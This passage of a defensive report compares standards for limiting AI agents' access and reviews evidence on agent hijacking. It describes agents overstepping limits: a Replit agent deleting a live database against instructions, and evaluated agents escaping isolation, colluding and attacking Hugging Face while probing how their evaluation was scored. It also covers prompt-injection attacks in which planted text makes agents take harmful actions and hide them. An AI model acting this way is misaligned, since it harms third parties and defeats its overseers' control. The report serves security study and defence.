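The company needs to write this rule only once, with references to whichever documents its customers and auditors use. Four separate sets of controls would soon become inconsistent. Where two texts differ in detail, the more detailed one is usually the safer choice. For example, limiting individual operations, as OWASP advises, also satisfies a requirement to limit tools, but limiting only tools may not meet OWASP's recommendation.

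### What all four leave open

None of the four offers a tested way to lower an agent's permissions based on what it has just read. Such a control would have been the most direct way to prevent the supplier fraud, because the agent would have lost access to bank details when it opened the email. NIST has raised the question of tracking where instructions come from, and OWASP wants logs to record the origin of data, but logs would have helped only after the payment was made.

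Agents that serve several people at once can also reveal data to the wrong person. Suppose a clerk and a buyer share a chat channel with the agent, and only the buyer may see contract prices. If the buyer asks about a price, the clerk will see the answer too. *Identity and Authorization*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, describes agents that act for several users with no way to restrict their output to what every recipient may see. Velida found a related weakness in the health agent, which shares stored tool responses across all sessions. With more than one user, it could show one person another's data. Storing each user's responses separately would fix that fault, but it would not help in a shared channel.

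Revoking an agent's access also doesn't recover data the agent has already shared. The commenter from Atsign, which sells a product to address this, argued that revocation has to reach data already delivered. If the accounts-payable company shuts down `ap-agent`, copies of its invoices may remain in the invoice-scanning agent's memory. OWASP's advice to wipe an agent's memory between tasks would help with copies held by the company's own agents, but not with copies held by someone else.

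Access control becomes harder when agents cross organisational boundaries. If a supplier's agent contacts `ap-agent` about an unpaid invoice and asks it to pay into a new account, the company needs to know whether the agent belongs to the supplier, whether the supplier has allowed it to change payment details, and who bears the loss if it has not. OWASP's signed messages establish only the first, and only if the company already has a trustworthy copy of the supplier's key. The CSA's signed credentials could establish the second if both companies trusted the same issuer. ISO 42001 calls for companies to divide responsibilities with their suppliers, which might settle the third in a contract, but it provides no way to check the agent's authority when the request arrives.

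Sotiropoulos rates the registries that would help agents identify each other as well supported in standards but weakly implemented. He describes a single layer for trust, policy and audit across different platforms as the "ultimate destination". Until something like it exists, the accounts-payable company can have its agent treat the supplier's agent the way it should treat a supplier's email, as a source of requests with no authority. It can also have a member of staff phone the supplier before anyone changes the account.

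## Which documents are final, and which have legal force?

A customer that tells the accounts-payable company to "comply with NIST's guidance on AI agents" is asking for something NIST has not finished. NIST's advice to give each agent its own identity, keep its credentials short-lived and use human approval sparingly comes from a blog post. The table lists the main documents as of December 2026. A dash means no next step is known.

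| Issuer | Document | Latest version | Stage | Certification or assessment | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition, August 2026 | Final | No | — |
| OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 edition, December 2025 | Final | No | — |
| OWASP | Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 1.1, December 2025 | Final | No | — |
| OWASP | AI Security Verification Standard | 1.0 | Final | Testers can assess against it | Version 1.01 |
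| OWASP | Agent Control Standard | 0.1.0, 2026 | Early version | No | Further versions |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, January 2023 | Final, under revision | Self-assessment only | Comments on the 2.0 draft |
| NIST | Generative AI profile | July 2024 | Final | No | — |
| NIST | Critical infrastructure profile | April 2026 | Concept | No | The profile itself |
| NIST | SP 800-53 | Revision 5, release 5.2.0, August 2025 | Final | Yes, by assessors | — |
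| NIST | Control overlays (COSIS) | Outline, January 2026 | Discussion draft | No | First public drafts |
| NIST | Cyber SI Profile | December 2025 | Preliminary draft | No | Full public draft |
| NIST | Agent identity concept paper | February 2026 | Concept | No | Draft project description |
| NIST | Token protection guidelines | September 2026 | Final | No | — |
| NIST | Taxonomy of attacks on AI | March 2025 | Final, new edition in draft | No | Comments close December 18 |
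| ISO/IEC | 42001, AI management systems | 2023 | Final | Certification | — |
| ISO/IEC | 42006, rules for 42001 auditors | 2025 | Final | Accreditation of certifiers | — |
| ISO/IEC | 27001, information security | 2022 | Final | Certification | — |
| ISO/IEC | 27002, security guidance | 2022 | Final | No | — |
| ISO/IEC | 22989, AI vocabulary | 2022 | Final, with amendments in progress | No | Amendment on generative AI |
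| ISO/IEC | 27090, threats to AI systems | Committee draft in 2025 | Draft at that date | No | — |
| CSA | AI Controls Matrix | 1.1, June 2026 | Final | STAR for AI | — |
| CSA | Agentic AI Identity and Access Management | August 2025 | Published paper | No | — |
| CSA | Agentic Trust Framework | February 2026 | Published, still developing | No | — |
| CSA | Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane | June 2026 | Open peer review | No | Final paper |

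### What "final" means for each body

NIST develops its guidance through public drafts. It uses a concept paper or outline to invite comments on what it should write, and a preliminary draft to get feedback on its approach. The initial public draft contains the full proposed text. After a comment period, NIST revises the text, sometimes through a second draft, and publishes the final version. NIST decides which comments to accept, without a vote.

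A document's status can change quickly. NIST's token guidelines were still a draft when Fisher and Galluzzo recommended them in their August post, and NIST finalized them 19 days later. Final documents can change too. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is "intended to be a living document", and NIST says it will review it regularly to decide whether it needs an update.

NIST plans to publish blog posts, an online resource hub and formal publications on agent identity. Only the formal publications would normally have a draft and a comment period. Booth's October blog post on design tenets therefore has less standing than readers might assume from seeing it on a NIST website.

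An ISO standard needs the approval of national standards bodies. Committee members first approve a new project, and experts write a working draft and then a committee draft. The resulting draft international standard goes to a 12-week ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If the draft needs technical changes, a final draft goes to a second, eight-week ballot. ISO reviews each published standard at least every five years, so a review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due by 2028.

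OWASP's volunteers release an edition when the project leaders consider it ready. OWASP launched the first public draft of the agentic list, along with a consultation, at an online meeting in 2025. According to OWASP, the expert review board included representatives of the European Commission, but official participation does not make the list US or EU policy. OWASP (2025) dates the list December 9, 2025 but titles it "for 2026", so references to a 2025 list and a 2026 list may mean the same document.

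Much of OWASP's influence comes from companies that adopt its work. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now refer to the Threats and Mitigations taxonomy or build it into their products. The Agent Control Standard is at a much earlier stage. Pillar Security gives its version as 0.1.0, and by convention a specification below version 1.0 may still change a lot.

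A CSA working group writes a draft and opens it to public comment. The CSA calls this peer review, but it is closer to NIST's comment periods than to academic journal refereeing. A paper that has completed this process is the CSA's published advice. Companies can be assessed against the matrix, but not against the identity paper.

### How far behind is NIST?

In January 2026, NIST planned to publish drafts of the overlays' introductory volume and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on June 30. More drafts would follow through 2026 and 2027, and NIST would finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". When NIST updated the project page on October 20, 2026, the January outline was still the latest draft material there. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), the project's list of publications, included only one finished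 report, the 2025 attack taxonomy.

The delay matters most for agents because the agent volume comes last. NIST took about nine months to finalize its token guidelines after the first public draft. If it published a draft of the agent volume in mid-2027 and worked at the same pace, the final version would appear in 2028. The new attack taxonomy may also affect the timing, because NIST intends it to inform future guides on securing these systems. The overlay team therefore has a reason to wait for the taxonomy's final text before choosing controls for agents.

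The agent identity project is at an even earlier stage. Booth and colleagues asked for comments on their concept paper by April 2, but in November NIST still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments", now with no closing date. NIST has not yet drafted a project description and is still considering whether to build a demonstration or produce something else. A company that plans to install an agent in 2027 should not wait for the result.

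### Certification and assessment

ISO writes 42001 but does not certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, and a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks that the certification body is competent. In the first stage of the initial audit, the auditors read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year during that time, and the company needs a full new audit to renew the certificate.

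ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for 42001 audits to the general standard for certification bodies. It covers what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. Some firms issue certificates without being accredited, so customers should ask who accredited the certifier. Even an accredited auditor works from samples and might never open the records of `ap-agent`, although the agent is within the certificate's scope.

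STAR for AI gives customers more detail about a company's controls than an ISO certificate does. At Level 1, the company answers the CSA's questionnaire and posts the answers in a public registry, where a customer could read how it says it restricts an agent's tools. Nobody outside the company has to check the answers at this level. Level 2 adds outside evidence, including an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

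OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is the most useful of these documents for testing an agent directly. OWASP says it has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapters on access control, agents and the Model Context Protocol. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for all AI systems, Level 2 for those that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for those that need protection from sophisticated attackers. The accounts-payable agent should meet at least Level 2 because it releases money.

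Requirement C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A company could pass by replacing the agent's mail key once a year, even though a thief could use a stolen key for months. OWASP does not certify products against the standard, so the value of a successful test depends on who ran it.

Assessors check SP 800-53 controls using a companion document, SP 800-53A, which explains how to assess each one by examining records, interviewing staff and testing the system. Federal agencies use the results when deciding whether to grant a system an authorization to operate. The AI RMF has no equivalent scheme. A company can say it follows the framework, but NIST does not certify this.

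### How voluntary documents gain legal force

SP 800-53 has the clearest legal force. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires US agencies to protect their information systems, and FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard, requires them to choose controls from SP 800-53. These requirements also cover systems that contractors run for an agency, but national security systems follow separate rules. The White House budget office normally gives agencies a year to bring existing systems into line with a new version.

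The accounts-payable company has no such duty when it pays its own suppliers. If it ran the same agent for a federal agency, the baseline for that system's impact level would apply. An official could still accept a documented weakness and let the system run.

The AI RMF has much less force, and the OECD's entry on it, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), describes it as non-binding. It may become more important inside government. Slides by Schlenoff, a NIST official, mention plans for guidance on how agencies can use the framework to carry out White House budget office policy on AI.

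#### Contracts

A contract can make almost any of these documents binding on the companies that sign it. The US Defense Department does this on a large scale, requiring contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements that NIST derived from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. In November 2025 the department began adding a verification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, to its contracts. Depending on the contract, the company either assesses itself or needs an outside assessor.

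Although SP 800-171 does not mention AI agents, it requires companies to apply least privilege and to limit access by "processes acting on behalf of authorized users". A contractor that lets an agent read this information therefore has a contractual duty to limit the agent's access.

Private customers can be more specific. OWASP suggests using individual requirements from its verification standard when choosing AI vendors, and advises including the version number, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". A reference without a version points to the latest text, so a volunteer's edit could change the vendor's obligations. OWASP locks each finished version to prevent this. A contract that says only "follow OWASP" would leave it unclear which document applies.

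#### US state laws

A few states give companies legal credit for following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, although the act does not name it. The defence would not help the accounts-payable company after the supplier fraud, because the act's bans do not cover being tricked into paying a criminal.

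A 2025 Montana law requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a risk management policy that takes account of the AI RMF, ISO's AI standard or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act named both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 and offered companies that followed them a defence in cases about high-risk decisions, such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed the act to June 30, 2026 and continued to debate a replacement, so a company should check the current statute before relying on that defence.

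None of these three acts, as passed, sets rules for what an agent may access. Older cybersecurity laws come closer, because they give legal weight to documents that contain access controls. Since 2018, Ohio has let companies defend themselves against some lawsuits over personal data breaches by showing that they follow SP 800-53, the ISO 27000 series or certain other frameworks. If a thief copied the agent's mail key and read personal data in the mailbox, the company might try this defence. The people suing could reply that the company had not followed those frameworks, because the key had needless permission to send and delete mail.

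#### European harmonised standards

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not create this presumption by itself, because the act requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the system itself meets the law. The European bodies have therefore drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286.

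The act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the standards were late. Under the proposal, the duties would start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as screening job applicants and scoring credit. Providers need to check which date now applies to them. The duties probably wouldn't apply to the accounts-payable agent, because paying suppliers is not on the act's list of high-risk uses.

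The act does not mention AI agents. It requires high-risk systems to keep event logs, allow human oversight and resist attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change how the systems behave. A company that sells an agent for screening job applicants could cite the agent's narrow permissions as part of its protection against such attacks, but the act does not specify which tools the agent may use.

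## Do the recommended controls prevent the failures seen in practice?

Even a control required by law or contract has to suit the failure it is meant to prevent. An agent may have more access than it needs, like the accounts-payable agent, whose mail key lets it delete messages. It may misuse access it properly holds, for instance by releasing a payment requested in a fraudulent email. Or it may gain access that nobody gave it, for instance by logging in with a manager's password it found in a shared folder.

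| Failure | Controls that address it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has more access than it needs | Least privilege, narrow scopes, removal of unused tools and keys | Everything the task really does need |
| The agent misuses access it properly holds | Authorization of each action, separation of duties, spending caps, human approval | Harm that breaks no written rule |
| The agent obtains access nobody gave it | Network isolation, secrets stored out of the agent's reach, short-lived credentials, monitoring, fast shutdown | Flaws in the software that isolates the agent |

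The supplier fraud involved both excess access, to bank details, and misuse of the permission to pay invoices.

All of these failures can happen without an attacker. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, distinguishes hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of the agent, from misbehaviour, which it says happens because developers have no methods to guarantee that agents behave reliably. Researchers have measured hijacking more often, but they have mostly tested the model rather than the permissions around it.

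### How often attackers can hijack an agent

NIST published an early set of tests in January 2025 in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. The agent tested ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

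The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five kinds of malicious task, from 57 per cent when the testers tried each attack once to 80 per cent when they tried it 25 times.

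That model is long out of date, but the tests are still a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate when the testers used only attacks the developer knew about.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants hijacked every model at least once, and success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

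The rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. In nearly every scenario, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply, so the rates exclude hijackings the user could have noticed. They also count every try, including the three-quarters that participants never submitted for judging. But participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker seldom would. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Several companies whose models were tested sponsored the competition, and some of their staff are co-authors.

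Even 0.5 per cent is one success in 200 attempts. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing, and the accounts-payable agent reads them all.

Removing unused permissions, as least privilege requires, would probably have stopped few of the competition's attacks, because the organisers chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a planted message gets it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. An email assistant might well have permission to do that.

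NIST's own account, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, adds that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was rarely true. A company therefore cannot infer a model's security from its general ability, and if it switches to a less resistant model to save money, attackers may already know how to hijack that model.

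Newer models are harder to attack successfully. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic called a later model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on the external benchmark.

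This is real progress, though zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent. The browser result also applies to Anthropic's own software, and a company that builds its own agent around the same model may not have the same safeguards. Comparing developers is even harder, because only one of the three that VentureBeat compared early in 2026 had published attack success rates over repeated attempts, or with its safeguards switched on and off.

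Many companies use older or smaller models because they are cheap. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a November test of whether planted instructions could corrupt compliance documents that models wrote from synthetic source material. The attacks succeeded 84 to 90 per cent of the time against three small open models, 55.8 per cent against GPT-4o and 10.7 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks meant to falsify content succeeded against GPT-4o in every trial.

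### Tests of the permission limits themselves

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple form of least privilege. The model chose the tools it would need before it read any outside data, and then lost access to the others. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from more than half to about 7 per cent, and the agent completed ordinary tasks as well as before.

In 17 per cent of the test cases, the tools for the legitimate task were also enough for the attack, so filtering out the others did not help. The filter also suited only tasks whose tools the model could predict in advance. Both problems apply to the accounts-payable agent, which needs the payment tool for genuine invoices and whose next steps depend on an email it has to read first.

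*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design called CaMeL. For the accounts-payable agent it would work like this:

1. One model sees only the clerk's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. It never reads the supplier's email.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the values the program needs, such as an invoice number.
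3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values and their origins against the company's rules.

Such a rule could reject any account number that came from an email, regardless of the hidden line's wording, if the software tracked the number through any edit to the supplier's record.

CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. That drop seems acceptable for payments. But somebody has to write the rules, and the second model can still extract a wrong amount from a misleading email. The design also works best when the clerk's request is specific enough for the first model to plan from.

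Both studies used simulated workplaces and models that are now old. They also tested only restrictions on tools and data, so they are not evidence that separate agent identities or short-lived tokens work, though OWASP, NIST and the CSA all recommend both. Engineers still have good reasons to expect those measures to limit theft and help investigators.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers have broken defences whose developers had reported no successful attacks. A limit written in ordinary code is less vulnerable to such attackers, because persuading the model does not change the code. An attacker has to find a mistake in the rule or in the software that enforces it.

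### Two failures in 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a software development service, deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, even though he had told it to make no changes. No attacker was involved. The agent had excess access because it could write to live data while doing development work.

Lemkin had given the model an instruction, but the agent's permissions did not enforce it. Under least privilege, the agent's credential would have covered only a test copy of the database, and the same mistake would have done little harm. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

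The following month, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. The tokens worked without the chatbot, so the thieves didn't have to trick it. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the thieves exported large amounts of data over about ten days and searched it for more passwords and keys.

Narrower token scopes would have reduced what the thieves could export, and shorter token lifetimes would have given them less time. Tying each token to a private key, as DPoP does, could have made the stolen copies useless, but only if the thieves could not reach the keys. Making the agent resist every prompt injection would not have helped.

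Attackers can also reach an agent through the software it downloads. Mario Vuksan's *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain. That is a strong claim, and Vuksan runs a company that sells supply-chain security. The practical point is still sound, because a rule that lets an agent download from an approved source does not check whether a particular package is safe.

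Agents that do security work need particular care because they often have broad access. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) shows how researchers turned agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against the users they were supposed to protect.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

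Hugging Face had not authorized these agents to enter its systems. Carefully limiting the agents' permissions on OpenAI's own services would not have protected Hugging Face once the agents could reach it. The controls that matter most in this case are isolation from the internet, limits on communication between agents, and monitoring that leads quickly to a shutdown.

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations that summer. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. Nobody could give a firmer number, which is evidence of poor monitoring.

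Cybersecurity experts quoted in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) said the test environments had lacked suitable technical controls and outside monitoring. The summer's events are therefore better evidence of what happens without these controls than of whether they work. The experts believe established security methods can largely control such agents. They may be right, but capable agents will test those methods harder than most human intruders do.

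### The October 2026 Key Practices

The Key Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say some may also suit companies that use such agents.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without being told to by the operator or an attacker. Those limits can be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The definition excludes prompt injection, so a company that used it for all its reporting would need another category for hijacked agents.

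The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, such as a blocked attempt to log in with a manager's password. Recording near-misses matters because when a control works, the near-miss is the only event to investigate.

The first practice contains ten technical recommendations. The most relevant to access are:

- Apply least privilege to the agent's access to information, systems and tools.
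- Restrict network access, where possible to a strict list of approved destinations, and send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Use infrastructure once and then discard it, where possible, and limit agents to intended channels of communication.
- Find and restrict the places where an agent could persist, copy a model or run one unmonitored.
- Prepare automated responses to defined events, and ways to stop an agent quickly.

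The agencies also recommend telling agents clearly what their task covers and what is off limits. Replit's agent violated a clear instruction, so such instructions work only alongside enforced limits.

The largest departure from older guidance is the advice to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Engineers usually plan for intruders and employees' mistakes, and treat the company's own software as something to protect. Under this advice, they must also treat the agent as a likely intruder. For the accounts-payable company, a forgotten administrator password on the agent's computer becomes urgent, even though no scope mentions it.

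There is less agreement about monitoring. According to CyberScoop, the agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models being tested. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that the leading companies rely almost entirely on such systems because agents produce more data than people can read. Critics also say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small evaluators, including METR, when they could hire established incident-response firms.

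### Who protects the organisations that agents attack?

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. The agencies do, however, advise operators to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and the guidance's eighth practice is titled "Coordinate with Affected Parties".

The criticism still applies, because the advice is voluntary and a reporting channel helps only victims that have noticed the intrusion and worked out whose agent was responsible. The problem was known before October 2026. Schmidt Sciences' workshop report *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) treated protecting third parties from malicious agents as a separate task from protecting agents and their users.

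Most guidance on agents' permissions is also written for the organisation that runs the agent, so it does not help when the operator is a criminal. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's threat report of August 2025. One person used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a compromised credential for remote network access to rob seventeen organisations over about three months. The attacker had no reason to apply least privilege, so the victims had to rely on Anthropic to detect the misuse and on their own access controls, such as a second login factor or early revocation of the stolen credential.

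### How many organisations apply the controls?

Surveys provide better data on the use of AI agents than on their safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62 per cent of organisations were experimenting with AI agents, but that figure does not show how many of the agents had their own identity or could reach live data.

SailPoint, which sells identity software, sponsored the 2025 survey *AI agents: The new attack surface*, in which 80 per cent of respondents said their companies' agents had taken unintended actions. Only 44 per cent said they had policies for securing agents. SailPoint benefits if readers find these figures alarming, and an unintended action can be trivial. The survey also predates OWASP's list for agents, so it cannot show whether anyone follows that list.

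Having a policy is also much easier than enforcing one. The accounts-payable company could truthfully report that it has a policy, even though its mail key never expires. The survey would be more useful if it asked what share of agents have credentials that never expire, or if auditors inspected a sample of agents.

### Can permissions govern what an agent does?

An old objection to access control is that it limits what someone can reach but not what they do there. In *Response to NIST Request for Information*, Piller (2026), a company founder, makes a version of this objection for agents, calling perimeter-based access controls "structurally insufficient" for agents that work across time, tools, services and chains of delegation.

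In a test by Reco, a security vendor, planted text led an agent to misuse access it had properly been given. The agent was preparing a follow-up for one customer and had permission to read all the company's sales records involved. Text in that customer's record led it to look up an unrelated company's deals, although its instructions told it never to follow directions found in records.

OWASP's per-action authorization takes context into account, so a policy service could refuse a query about one customer when the current task concerns another.

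This answers the objection for actions that pass through a checkpoint, if somebody has written a suitable rule and the agent cannot alter the facts the rule depends on. It takes more work than a fixed list of scopes. Banning a sales assistant from ever comparing two customers would make it less useful, so the company has to decide which comparisons are legitimate and keep revising the rule as people find new uses for the agent.

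Some harm involves no action that a policy service could refuse. In the competition's email scenario, the agent marked the deadline message as read and left it out of its summary. A rule could forbid an assistant from changing the mailbox when the user asked only for a summary, but leaving a message out requires no tool call. Falsifying a compliance document is similar, because an agent with permission to write the document can put false statements in it.

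The accounts-payable agent could do the same by omitting an overdue invoice from the list it gives the clerk. To catch that, somebody would have to compare the agent's list with one produced directly by the accounting system.
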